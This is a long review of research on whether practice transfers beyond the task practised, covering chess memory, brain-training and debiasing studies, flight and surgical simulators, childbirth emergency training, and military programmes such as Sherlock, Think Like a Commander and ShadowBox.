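*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested whether a chess master's memory for positions is a general ability by repeating an experiment of the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Three players looked at each position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, while others had pieces on random squares.

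| Player | Pieces placed correctly, real game | Pieces placed correctly, random board |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

Chase and Simon argued that everyone can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but that a beginner's items are single pieces while a master's are "chunks", groups of four or five pieces that often occur together. Moving the pieces to random squares breaks up the chunks, so the master's memory for the position is ordinary.

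If expertise consists largely of stored patterns, as Simon's account of intuition implies, it should be specific to a field. Recognizing an arrangement of pawns doesn't help anyone read an X-ray. Even in chess, the master had trouble with some real positions. He complained that he couldn't get the sense of a game stopped in the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he did better on quieter positions.

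Chase and Simon tested only one master, and later studies changed the result slightly. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that used random boards. The strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's own. Players recalled about one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, compared with about five on real positions. Most of the experiments had too few players for the small difference on random boards to reach statistical significance.

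In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) found that experts remembered scrambled material from their own field better than novices did in 49 of 55 experiments. The experiments covered music, programming and sport as well as games. Skill and recall correlated at .41, or .29 after a correction for unpublished results.

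This supports the theory of chunks, because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance even on a random board, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. It doesn't show that experts have better memories in general, since the scrambled material still came from their own field. Gobet and Simon cite a 1927 study in which chess masters outperformed other people on memory tests with chess material but not on unrelated tests.

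Chess players score higher than non-players on tests of general cognitive skills, according to *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017). Chess may have made them cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to take it up and keep playing. To find out which, researchers have to teach chess to some people and not to others.

### Chess lessons in English schools

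The best test of this kind involved 4,009 pupils in 100 English primary schools. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF announces eight new grants*, pupils would have an hour of chess a week for 30 weeks to develop their thinking and problem-solving skills. Sir Peter Lampl, the foundation's chairman, had played in the national under-11 championships and believed that chess had taught him to think.

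The chess lessons took place in the 2013/14 school year and usually replaced subjects such as music or PE, according to the foundation's report, *Chess in Primary Schools*. The researchers looked at the pupils' attainment a year after the lessons ended. Jerrim, Macmillan and Micklewright (2017) report no evidence of an effect on scores in mathematics, reading or science.

The researchers waited a year before testing, so they could have missed a benefit that faded sooner. Pupils also had only thirty hours of lessons, while serious players put in thousands. But a brief benefit would be of little use to a school, and few schools could offer much more than an hour a week. The trial is good evidence against teaching chess to raise marks in other subjects.

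Earlier studies had looked more promising, partly because they were weaker. When Sala and his colleagues set minimum standards for an analysis of cognitive training, they dropped 18 of the 24 studies in an earlier review of chess lessons. Most of the 18 had no test before the lessons, used questionnaires in place of tests, or let children choose whether to play.

### How the effect shrinks

That analysis, *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019), is a second-order meta-analysis, meaning it combines the results of other meta-analyses. It covers 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. Most of the data concern working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In a typical exercise, someone might hear a string of digits and repeat it backwards, with the string growing longer as they improve.

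Working-memory training produced near transfer. People who did it improved on other memory tests by 0.30 standard deviations more than people who didn't. Sala and Gobet report in *Working memory training in typically developing children* that children's gains were larger the more the test resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

Far transfer, to tests of reasoning, language or school subjects, was much smaller, and its size depended on what the comparison group did. Some studies compared trained people with a group that did nothing or something undemanding, such as watching videos. Others used an active control group, which did a different demanding activity, such as a version of the training that never got harder. The table gives the average far-transfer effect in standard deviations, before correction for unpublished studies.

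| Training | All studies | Active control groups only | Samples with active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.03 | 70 |
| Music lessons | 0.19 | 0.03 | 18 |
| Chess lessons | 0.13 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Non-action video games (adults) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Games combined with exercise | 0.15 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Action video games (adults) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 25 |

People who spend weeks on a programme meant to sharpen the mind expect to do better on the final test and may try harder. Suppose everyone improves by 0.20 standard deviations from taking the test a second time, and people who finish any demanding programme gain another 0.10 from extra effort. A useless programme would then beat a group that did nothing by 0.10, but would show no advantage over an active control group that finished a different demanding programme. Near transfer from working-memory training fell only from 0.30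 to 0.24 when the comparison was with active controls.

Small studies made the early results look better too. The typical study had about 20 people in each group, so a difference had to reach roughly 0.64 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.12, any study that found a significant benefit must have overestimated it at least fivefold. Journals prefer significant results, so they were most likely to publish these studies.

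After correcting for unpublished studies as well, Sala and colleagues put the far-transfer effect of working-memory training at 0.01. This correction is open to criticism because, when their correction methods gave several estimates and none was clearly different from zero, they generally used the one closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. But the 0.03 estimate doesn't depend on this choice. Its 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.07, so any real benefit is probably too small to be worth weeks of practice.

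An active control group could also hide a benefit if its own activity improved thinking. That seems unlikely to explain much here, because the control activities varied widely and most effects were still near zero.

### Musicians and older adults

Other researchers dispute the finding on music. In a separate analysis published in 2020, Sala and Gobet concluded that music lessons have no effect on cognition in studies with active control groups or random assignment. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of the same data, argues that they treated studies inconsistently by leaving out measures of near transfer in one set but not another. The reanalysis found a statistically significant benefit and did not confirm that random assignment made a difference. The paper still leaves open whether far transfer from music exists, whether it is large enough to matter and whether the lessons cause it.

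The most striking evidence for lasting benefits comes from ACTIVE, an American trial with 2,802 people aged 65 or over. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to no training. In the speed training, people had to find objects quickly on a screen as the task became harder. Training ran for about six weeks in sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, and some people had booster sessions roughly one and three years later.

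UF Health's *Decades later, brain training lowers dementia risk* summarises the results. After five years, trained people reported less difficulty than the untrained group with tasks such as cooking and managing money. After ten years, those who had trained in reasoning or speed still had better cognitive scores. Less difficulty with everyday tasks would be far transfer if the reports were accurate, but they came from people who knew they had been trained.

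Coe and colleagues (2026) then used insurance records to see which of just over 2,000 people had received a dementia diagnosis within 20 years. Nearly half of the untrained group had, and the risk was about 25% lower among those who had done the speed training and at least one booster session, according to *Brain training could delay dementia for years*. Memory and reasoning training had no significant effect.

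Participants' expectations of the training are unlikely to affect a diagnosis many years later, so the lack of an active control group is less of a problem here than usual. Attendance is a bigger problem, because people who return for another session after a year are probably healthier than those who drop out, and the untrained group includes both kinds of people. Comparing three kinds of training, with and without boosters, also gives researchers several chances to find one good result by luck. The finding deserves a replication designed specifically to test speed training with boosters. Even if it replicates, a lower risk of dementia in old age doesn't show that the training improves healthy people's judgment at work.

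### Teaching a rule

Some training seems to carry over more widely. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. For example, one excellent lunch is weak evidence that a restaurant should hire the cook. After a short session, people used the rule more often and more sensibly on everyday problems, including kinds the training examples had not covered. In another experiment, the researchers telephoned students from a statistics course and pretended to be surveying opinions about sport. Students called at the end of term gave more statistical answers than those called at the beginning.

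Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett studied longer training in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988). Over two years, graduate students in psychology and medicine became better at applying statistical ideas to everyday questions, while those in law and chemistry did not. The chemistry students are a useful comparison because they presumably worked as hard as the psychology students but were taught less about variable evidence. However, the students had chosen their own subjects, so those in psychology may have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning.

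Psychologists have also tried to train people out of particular biases. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports that early attempts had little success. Its two experiments, which followed people over time, found medium to large improvements from a single training session. These were laboratory results, however, and people who have just learned about a bias may look out for it when a psychologist tests them.

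Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to avoid this problem. They gave 290 graduate students a training game designed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The students also solved a business case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, about whether to enter a race. Nobody told them the case was connected to the game. Because of their timetables, some did the case before the training and some after.

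Trained students were less likely to make the reckless choice to race. The published abstract puts the reduction at 19%, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* gives 29%. Both could be right if, for example, 66% of untrained students and 47% of trained ones chose to race, a difference of 19 percentage points, or 29% of the untrained rate. The effect was as strong after six weeks or more as after 11 days.

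The study's main weakness is that it used only one case, in which the cautious answer was correct. Trained students were also less confident in their choices. A course that just made people more hesitant would have produced the same result, and would do harm where the bold choice is correct. Sellier and colleagues mention a related objection, that debiasing may interfere with rules of thumb that usually work. A fairer test would include a second case in which the evidence supports going ahead. The timetables also did not assign students at random, although it is hard to see why they would have sorted students by how biased they were.

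In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported that a college course reduced several biases by more than 0.80 standard deviations and that the gains lasted at least 16 months. If scores are normally distributed, a student who took the course would have at least a 71% chance of being less biased than one who didn't. The corresponding figure for the hour-long forecasting course, which was tested on real events, was 58% to 66%. The larger figure is weaker evidence of benefits outside the classroom if the test problems closely resembled those in the course.

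### Capacities and rules

Brain-training companies try to improve a capacity, such as working memory, that people use in nearly everything they do, so that every task that depends on it becomes easier. The evidence suggests that people mostly get better at the exercises themselves. Someone who practises remembering digits may learn to group them into dates, but that trick doesn't help with following an argument.

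A statistics teacher gives students a rule without changing their mental capacities. The law of large numbers applies to cooks, drug trials and football teams, so the rule is the element these problems share. A rule also explains how the exceptional person in the area experiment improved on circles after practising on rectangles. Transfer through rules is therefore compatible with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, although they thought it was rare.

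Rules may also take less practice to learn than capacities. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2021) found that watching someone else being trained improved people's judgment more than practising alone. One rule the researchers taught was to average one's own estimate with another person's, which applies to almost any quantity.

However, researchers have tested the teaching of rules less rigorously than brain training. Sellier and colleagues compared trained students with students who had not yet been trained, the kind of comparison that made working-memory programmes look useful. The benefit of learning a rule might also shrink if the comparison group had spent the same time on another serious course. It probably wouldn't vanish, because a student who has never heard of the law of large numbers is unlikely to start using it just by trying harder.

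A rule also works only if people notice that it applies, and it doesn't supply the facts they need, such as how often patients recover without treatment.

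## Pilots and surgeons trained on simulators

Simulators make it easier for people to notice when a lesson applies, because practice resembles the job and the same cues require the same response in both. Simulator training is useful even if it produces only near transfer, which means that skills carry over to closely similar tasks. Researchers can check for near transfer by watching people do the job.

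### Hours saved in the air

Aviation researchers judge a simulator by how much flying it saves. The usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio, which Sugjoon Yoon (2019) credits to a 1971 paper by Roscoe. It divides the hours saved in the aircraft by the hours spent in the simulator:

ratio = (*C* − *E*) / *S*

*C* is the number of flight hours students need without a simulator, *E* is the number they need after simulator training, and *S* is the number of hours they spend in the simulator.

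Suppose students usually need ten hours in the air to master a set of manoeuvres, but only seven if they first spend five hours in a simulator. The ratio is (10 − 7) / 5 = 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of flying. Total training rises from ten hours to twelve, so the simulator is worth using only if its hours are cheaper or safer than flying. If another five simulator hours cut the flying to six hours, the ratio for all ten simulator hours would be 0.4, and each of the extra five would save only 12 minutes.

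The ratio falls because students soon learn most of what a simulator can teach, such as the order of steps in a procedure. They mostly have to learn the rest, such as the feel of a real landing, in the aircraft.

Povenmire and Roscoe measured this decline in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972). They randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple ground trainer, alongside lessons in a light aircraft. The table covers the 46 students who passed.

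| Trainer hours | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | | | |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three trainer hours saved more than an hour of flying, perhaps because students on the ground can repeat an exercise immediately. With an instructor, the trainer cost $16 an hour and the aircraft $22, so a trainer hour paid for itself if it saved at least 0.73 of a flight hour (16/22). Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that the savings from each additional trainer hour fell below that level between the fourth and fifth hours.

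Military aircraft cost far more to fly. Orlansky and String (1977), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training*, put the operating cost of simulators at 5% to 20% of the aircraft's. At 5%, an hour in the simulator pays for itself if it saves three minutes of flying, not counting the price of the simulator.

The exact ratios are uncertain. In the three-hour group 93% of students passed, compared with 59% of the 11-hour group and 70% of those with no trainer hours. These differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the three-hour average includes weaker students whom the 11-hour average leaves out, so the real ratio falls even faster than it does in the table. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's flying had reached the passing standard, regardless of when the student took the test. By this measure the savings were almost the same, but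 students varied so much that the differences were not statistically significant.

The ratio also depends on how instructors use the trainer. In 1969, 11 hours in the same type of trainer had saved 11 hours of flying. Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the trainer worked better then because it was new and the instructors were enthusiastic, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Other experiments have also mostly found that simulators help pilots. Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training* describes a 1992 meta-analysis by the US Navy's training research centre, which reviewed 247 articles and reports and found 26 experiments with enough data to pool. Nineteen of these concerned jet pilots, and in more than 90% of their comparisons, training in both a simulator and an aircraft gave better results than aircraft training alone. This count doesn't show how large the advantage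 was or whether it was worth the cost.

### Gallbladder operations

Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder with long instruments passed through small cuts, while watching a screen. Bile duct injuries increased when they adopted this method in the 1980s, so they had a strong reason to look for ways to practise away from patients.

Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002), in *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, randomly assigned 16 surgical residents at Yale to their normal training or to the same training plus a simulator. The simulator showed simple shapes rather than organs, and residents held a sphere inside a virtual cube with one instrument while burning a target on it with the other. They continued until they matched experienced surgeons' scores twice in a row, which took three to eight sessions of about an hour each.

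Each resident then helped remove a real patient's gallbladder, supervised by a surgeon who didn't know which group the resident was in. Two other investigators, who also didn't know the residents' groups, watched videos of the operations and marked which of eight kinds of error occurred in each minute. The simulator group averaged 1.19 errors per operation and the other group 7.38. According to the paper's abstract, the simulator group was also 29% faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

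The result is impressive for a few hours' practice, though it comes from only 16 people. The researchers chose a simple technical task. They scored residents only on separating the gallbladder from the liver, after the team had identified and cut the duct and artery, so the test didn't include deciding what to cut. They also didn't check whether fewer errors led to fewer complications.

Later trials gave weaker results. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* (Humm, Mohan et al., 2022) reviewed 18 randomised trials in which trainees removed a gallbladder from a patient or a pig. Trainees who used virtual reality finished about eight minutes sooner than those who got no extra training, and scored higher on one standard rating scale but not on another. They did no better than trainees who had practised on physical models, often little more than a box with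 holes for the instruments.

More recent reviews describe similar findings. In a German trial summarised in the 2025 review *Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency*, students who had practised in virtual reality took about a quarter less time than untrained students, but raters did not score their technique significantly higher. *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training*, from 2026, includes a study in which virtual reality and a box trainer improved students' skills about equally. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising at all, and a cheap box trainer may be enough.

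One trial in Humm and colleagues' review came close to deliberate practice. All 16 surgical trainees followed their usual programme, and some also did simulator exercises chosen using feedback on their own performance. In real operations, the trainees who did these exercises had a median score of 17.0, compared with 12.5 for the others.

### Test scores and patients

*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011), the largest review of medical simulation, pooled 609 studies of 35,226 trainees to compare simulation with no training. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. The effects on skill and behaviour are for how well people worked, not how fast.

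| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, usually on a multiple-choice test | 118 | 1.20 | 1.04 to 1.35 |
| Skill in a test setting | 426 | 1.09 | 1.03 to 1.16 |
| Behaviour with real patients | 50 | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.96 |
| Effects on patients, such as complications | 32 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The effect on patients was less than half the effect on skill tests. Part of this gap is expected, because a patient's recovery depends on much besides one person's technique. But the skill tests also favoured the training. Most used the simulator that people had trained on, and only about 16% used a different one. In addition, 405 of the 609 studies had no comparison group and only tested people before and after training.

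An effect of 0.50 on patients would still be valuable. But the rows of the table come from different studies, so the table doesn't show how much of a gain on the simulator carries over to the clinic. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same trainees from the simulator to their patients.

Some nursing schools have gone further and use simulation in place of some of the time students would spend with patients. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing*, a recent review, found three studies that compared whole courses with more or less simulation. Two found similar results for both groups, one of them on the licensing exam, and the third found better results with more simulation. These findings are reassuring about exams, but only indirect evidence of how well the graduates care for patients.

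### Thirty minutes on stuck shoulders

The best-known evidence that simulation helps patients comes from childbirth. In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head is out but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have a few minutes to free it with one of several manoeuvres, and pulling too hard can damage the nerves of the baby's arm.

Southmead Hospital in Bristol introduced compulsory training for shoulder dystocia in 2000. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (Crofts et al., 2016) describes it as a 30-minute practical session within a one-day course. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott et al., 2008) compared the hospital's records for 1996–99 and 2001–04. Among births with shoulder dystocia, the share of babies injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Shoulder dystocia training improves neonatal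 outcomes* (2008). The share of these births in which staff used the manoeuvre of delivering the baby's rear arm rose from 7.4% to 19.8%, which suggests that they were doing what the course had taught.

A before-and-after study can't rule out other improvements in the hospital's care over those years. Trained staff might also have begun to record milder cases as shoulder dystocia, which would lower the injury rate without preventing any injuries. Draycott had consulted for a company that makes a birth simulator, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

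A separate before-and-after study, *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011), helps answer whether staff began recording more mild cases after training. Nerve injuries fell from 30% to 10.67% of births with shoulder dystocia, and from 0.40% to 0.14% of all vaginal births. If nearly all the injuries followed shoulder dystocia, staff recorded it in about 1.3% of births in both periods (0.40/30 and 0.14/10.67), so they hadn't started counting many more mild cases. The mothers' average body mass index and the babies' average weight also fell, which might have made births easier, but training was still associated with fewer injuries after the researchers adjusted for such differences. These results make it fairly likely that the training prevented injuries, though a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to receive it would be better evidence.

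### Why realism matters so little

Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) examined 24 studies that compared realistic simulators with simpler ones for teaching students to listen to the heart and lungs, perform surgical techniques, and handle complex tasks such as resuscitation. Both kinds gave better results than no training, but the realistic ones were only 1% to 2% better on average, and nearly all the studies found no significant advantage.

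A simulator can leave out anything that doesn't affect what the learner should do. A student learning to recognise a heart murmur needs to hear the right sound, and headphones can supply it without a lifelike chest. A nurse learning to spot an infected baby needs to see subtle changes in colour and activity, so a realistic doll that never changes would not teach her this. Seymour and colleagues' sphere looked nothing like a gallbladder, but residents had to steer two long instruments while watching a screen, as they do in surgery.

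*Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* recommends dropping the word "fidelity" because it covers both physical resemblance and "functional task alignment", which is how well the simulator's demands match those of the real task. The US Army Research Institute similarly reported that scientific evidence doesn't support the belief that a helicopter simulator must replicate the aircraft to train people well.

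Motion seats, an expensive way to make simulators more realistic, made no significant difference to pilots' performance in 13 of the 18 comparisons in Walker's *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training*. They made performance worse in four and improved it in one. More detailed visuals improved performance in some respects. But Walker measured performance in the simulator, and detailed scenery may make a simulator easier to fly without teaching pilots more about flying an aircraft.

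### Practice that makes people worse

Simulator training can also do harm, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. The ratio would then be below zero, because people who trained on the simulator would need more flight hours than those who hadn't.

In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (2004) concluded that the tail fin had broken off because of the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the design of the rudder system and parts of the airline's training programme as contributing factors.

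The first officer had attended the programme in 1997, according to Plane & Pilot's *Pedal To The Metal*. Instructors taught pilots that they could use the rudder to help control a roll. In one simulator exercise, they told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy Boeing 747, whose wake can shake a following aircraft, and the simulator then produced an extreme bank. The Board found that this exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence and taught him to use the controls in ways that would have a very different and surprising effect in flight (FAA, 2022).

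The Board wrote "could have" because a single accident can't show what the pilot would have done without the exercise. It also found that he tended to overreact to wake turbulence. The aircraft left little room for error, because its rudder pedals were the lightest of any airliner the Board tested and became more sensitive at speed, according to AINonline's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007).

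A Norwegian experiment measured negative transfer directly. Våpenstad, Hofstad and colleagues (2017), in *Lack of Transfer of Skills After Virtual Reality Simulator Training*, randomly assigned medical students to a surgical simulator or to no practical training. The simulator's handles pushed back to imitate the resistance of tissue. After the simulator group had practised for about three hours, 16 trained students and 14 untrained ones removed a gallbladder from a pig's liver in a box. Two surgeons who didn't know who had trained gave the untrained students significantly higher scores on three of four measures.

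Våpenstad and colleagues blame the handles, which had unrealistic friction. An earlier study found that skills did transfer from the same simulator software with different handles and the force feedback switched off. But that study also differed in using surgical residents and real patients, so the handles aren't the only possible explanation. If the handles were to blame, the attempt at realism made the simulator worse by teaching students to respond to a false cue.

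Students who passed the simulator's tests in fewer attempts scored higher on the pig's liver (the correlation between attempts and scores was −.66). Their simulator results could therefore identify the more capable students, even though practising on the simulator apparently didn't help them. The same could be true of therapists' interpersonal skill scores.

### Procedures and open-ended judgment

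The evidence for simulators is strongest for motor skills and set procedures. Of the studies that Cook and colleagues pooled, 158 were about minimally invasive surgery and 87 about resuscitation or trauma, but only 33 were about communication and team skills. They left out computer programs that come closer to training judgment, in which a learner questions a virtual patient and makes a diagnosis. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* summarises a separate meta-analysis of 50 studies of such programs, which found large effects compared with no training but small or non-significant effects compared with simulations that used people.

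Judgment is harder to simulate because whoever writes the cases must already know which cues matter and how often each problem occurs. A class on freeing a baby's stuck shoulder simulates births in which the shoulder is stuck, so trainees can learn the manoeuvres but not how often a slow birth turns out to be harmless. Flight 587 may have involved a similar mistake, if a simulator exercise in which wake turbulence nearly overturned the aircraft led the first officer to expect the same in flight.

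Researchers learned which simulators worked by measuring performance on the real task or a close substitute. Povenmire and Roscoe relied on flight examiners, Seymour and colleagues on videos of operations, and the hospital in Bristol on records of injured babies. If Våpenstad and colleagues had not tested their students on a pig's liver, they would have known only that the students had passed every test on the simulator. Anyone who builds a surrogate for a more open-ended task, such as choosing a treatment strategy or an alignment project, needs a similar way to tell whether people who practise on it go on to make better choices.

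## Soldiers and technicians trained on hard cases

Several military programmes have tried to give trainees concentrated practice in judgment, much as a simulator lets a pilot practise a difficult landing twenty times in an afternoon. Their developers collect rare, difficult cases and present them close together, so that trainees see in weeks what they might otherwise see over years on the job. Robert Hoffman and his colleagues recommend this "tough case time compression" in their book *Accelerated Expertise* (2014). According to the blog Commoncog, the book grew out of meetings that the US Air Force Research Laboratory held in 2008 and 2009.

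Suppose a repair shop handles 300 aircraft parts a year, and one of them has an obscure fault. The shop will probably give that part to its best technician, so a trainee could work there for years without tracing such a fault himself. If someone turns 30 of these repairs into exercises, the trainee can attempt them all within a month.

### Sherlock

When an F-15 fighter part seems to be failing, technicians connect it to a large test station, which sends signals through the part and measures what comes back. If a test fails, the fault may be in the part, the cables or the station itself. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* explains why trainees were slow to learn how to find the fault. The shop's first priority was to keep planes flying, so the most experienced technicians took the hardest repairs.

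Sherlock was a computer program with 34 such problems. In most of them, as in a real shop, the fix suggested in the manual didn't work. The trainee then had to work out which components the signal had passed through and choose where to measure it. If he got stuck, he could ask for hints at up to five levels, from a summary of what he had done to detailed instructions for the next step.

The Air Force tested Sherlock on 32 technicians with beginning or intermediate skills. Researchers paired technicians with similar test scores, then randomly assigned one of each pair to about 20 hours on Sherlock over three weeks. The others continued their usual on-the-job training. The technicians took a verbal troubleshooting test before and after, in which they talked through how they would find a fault. The testers didn't know who had used Sherlock.

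The two groups started at 56 and 53 points. After the training, the Sherlock group was about 20 points ahead, and still about 15 points ahead five to six months later. The lasting gain is good evidence that the technicians had learned more than how to take the test.

Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, reports a trial of a second version of Sherlock. The trial compared 18 technicians who used it with 23 who didn't, and with 13 masters of the job. The masters averaged 124 months of experience in the job, and the others averaged 33. All three groups also took tests on equipment that was new to them.

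| Average score after training | No Sherlock | Sherlock | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal test, equipment Sherlock taught | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Written test, equipment Sherlock taught | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Verbal test, new equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Written test, new equipment | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The Sherlock group also swapped far fewer components. Technicians tend to swap components when they have run out of better ideas. The group's verbal scores on the equipment they had studied varied little, with a standard deviation of 5, compared with 37 for the technicians who hadn't used Sherlock. The program seems to have brought nearly everyone up to a high standard.

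Supporters have claimed that 20 to 25 hours of Sherlock improved technicians' handling of rare, difficult faults about as much as four years on the job. The second trial shows how much this estimate depends on the test. The masters had 91 months' more experience than the other technicians. If skill grows steadily over that time, the Sherlock group's lead on new equipment equaled 5.7 years of experience on the verbal test (27 points, against the masters' lead of 36) and 3.8 years on the written one (8 points, against 16). On equipment it had studied, the Sherlock group scored higher than the masters, so the calculation gives no sensible answer there.

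The calculation also assumes that the younger technicians would become like the masters, though people who stay in a job for ten years may have been better at it from the start. The masters presumably also knew many things that the tests didn't cover.

Even if the four-year figure is right, it is less surprising than it sounds. If senior technicians take the hardest repairs, a trainee's first four years may include only a few dozen hours of difficult fault-finding. Sherlock gave trainees about that much in three weeks.

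The technicians without Sherlock spent those weeks on ordinary work, so neither trial shows that the computer was necessary. Twenty hours on the same faults with a good instructor might have worked as well. Shute (1991) reviewed four computer tutors, including Sherlock, and concluded that they speed up learning without lowering the final standard. But the Sherlock tests measured how people talked or wrote about repairs, so they don't show whether planes returned to service sooner.

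### Think Like a Commander

Researchers at the US Army Research Institute got the idea for their programme from Soviet chess manuals. They believed that Soviet trainers taught players what made a move good, as was done elsewhere, but also drilled them until they used a grandmaster's habits of thought automatically. *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* (Shadrick and Lussier, 2004) describes an attempt to train officers the same way. The institute drew up eight habits from interviews with expert tacticians, such as treating the enemy as someone who thinks and keeping track of how long things take.

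Each session begins with a video, usually two to four minutes long, that presents a tactical problem. Every officer lists what a commander should consider before deciding. An instructor then leads a discussion in which officers have to defend their suggestions. Finally, they compare their original lists with about 16 points that a panel of experts thought important, and see which of the eight habits they neglected.

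Shadrick and Lussier followed 24 captains at Fort Knox through seven problems. The captains listed an average of 6.2 of the experts' points on the first problem, when they had 15 minutes, and 10.3 on the last, when they had three. They scored themselves, but when an expert checked their lists, the scores were only slightly lower and the improvement remained.

The study had no untrained group, and everyone did the problems in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier, though experts rated all the problems as about equally difficult. The captains may also have learned what sort of list the exercise called for. A second study lets us estimate how much this mattered.

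In *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007) gave three of the programme's problems to 143 officers who received no coaching or feedback. They listed 31% of the experts' points on the first problem and 39% on the second. The captains at Fort Knox went from 39% to 48% over their first two problems and reached 65% by the seventh. If the untrained officers improved because they had grown used to the task, the same effect could account for about 8 points of the captains' 26-percentage-point gain. The rest could be an effect of the training, though a comparison group would be better evidence than this estimate.

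Officers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan listed 40% of the points, and the others listed 33%. This suggests that the score reflects something officers learn in the field, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The lieutenant colonels averaged 21 years of service but scored only 39%. Shadrick and colleagues note that the trained captains scored well above them by the end of training.

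They also warn against reading too much into this. The two studies used different problems and time limits, and the captains at Fort Knox could look up the eight habits while they worked. Those captains scored 39% on their first problem, before any coaching, which already matched the lieutenant colonels. Captains are unlikely to start the course with the judgment of officers two ranks above them, so the scores probably aren't comparable.

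A low score may not mean poor judgment either. A lieutenant colonel with ten minutes to write may leave out points that seem too obvious to mention. Training could raise an officer's score by teaching him to write those points down, without changing his decisions. Shadrick and Lussier had not tested whether the skill carried over to more realistic exercises.

### ShadowBox

Expert coaching is expensive and experts are few, a shortage that also limits mentoring in alignment research. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, found a way for trainees to learn from experts who aren't present. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes his method, which Gary Klein later developed with him. A panel of experts works through a scenario in advance, ranking the options at each decision point and giving reasons. Trainees then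 do the same and compare their rankings and reasons with the panel's.

Suppose a nursing student gets this exercise:

> Mrs Hall, who is 82, usually takes her evening tablets without any trouble. Tonight she pushes the cup away and tells you they aren't hers. You have five more patients to see. Rank these by how much you want to know them:
>
> A. How serious it would be for her to miss one dose
>
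> B. Whether tonight's tablets look different from her usual ones
>
> C. Whether her daughter could persuade her to take them
>
> D. Whether she has seemed confused today

The student ranks them C, A, D, B, and writes that Mrs Hall needs her medicine and trusts her daughter. She then sees that most of the experts ranked them B, D, A, C. They explain that Mrs Hall may be right, since the pharmacy might have changed the brand or someone might have given her another patient's tablets. One expert put D first, because sudden confusion can be a sign of infection and matters more than a late dose.

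Finally, the student writes down what the experts noticed that she had missed. She might write that she was working out how to get Mrs Hall to take the tablets, while the experts wondered whether Mrs Hall had a good reason to refuse. The student is meant to learn from this comparison. Klein and Borders call the matching of rankings "just the hook" that gets trainees interested in the experts' reasons.

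The question in the example is about what to find out, because questions about what to do may not reveal differences in skill. When Klein's colleagues asked child protection workers to choose an action, the workers tended to follow official guidelines. Highly skilled workers differed more clearly from ordinary ones when asked about priorities or which signs to watch.

Hintze tested the method on newly promoted fire officers. Klein and Borders then tested it on Marines and soldiers, using scenarios about dealing with civilians. In one, Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children.

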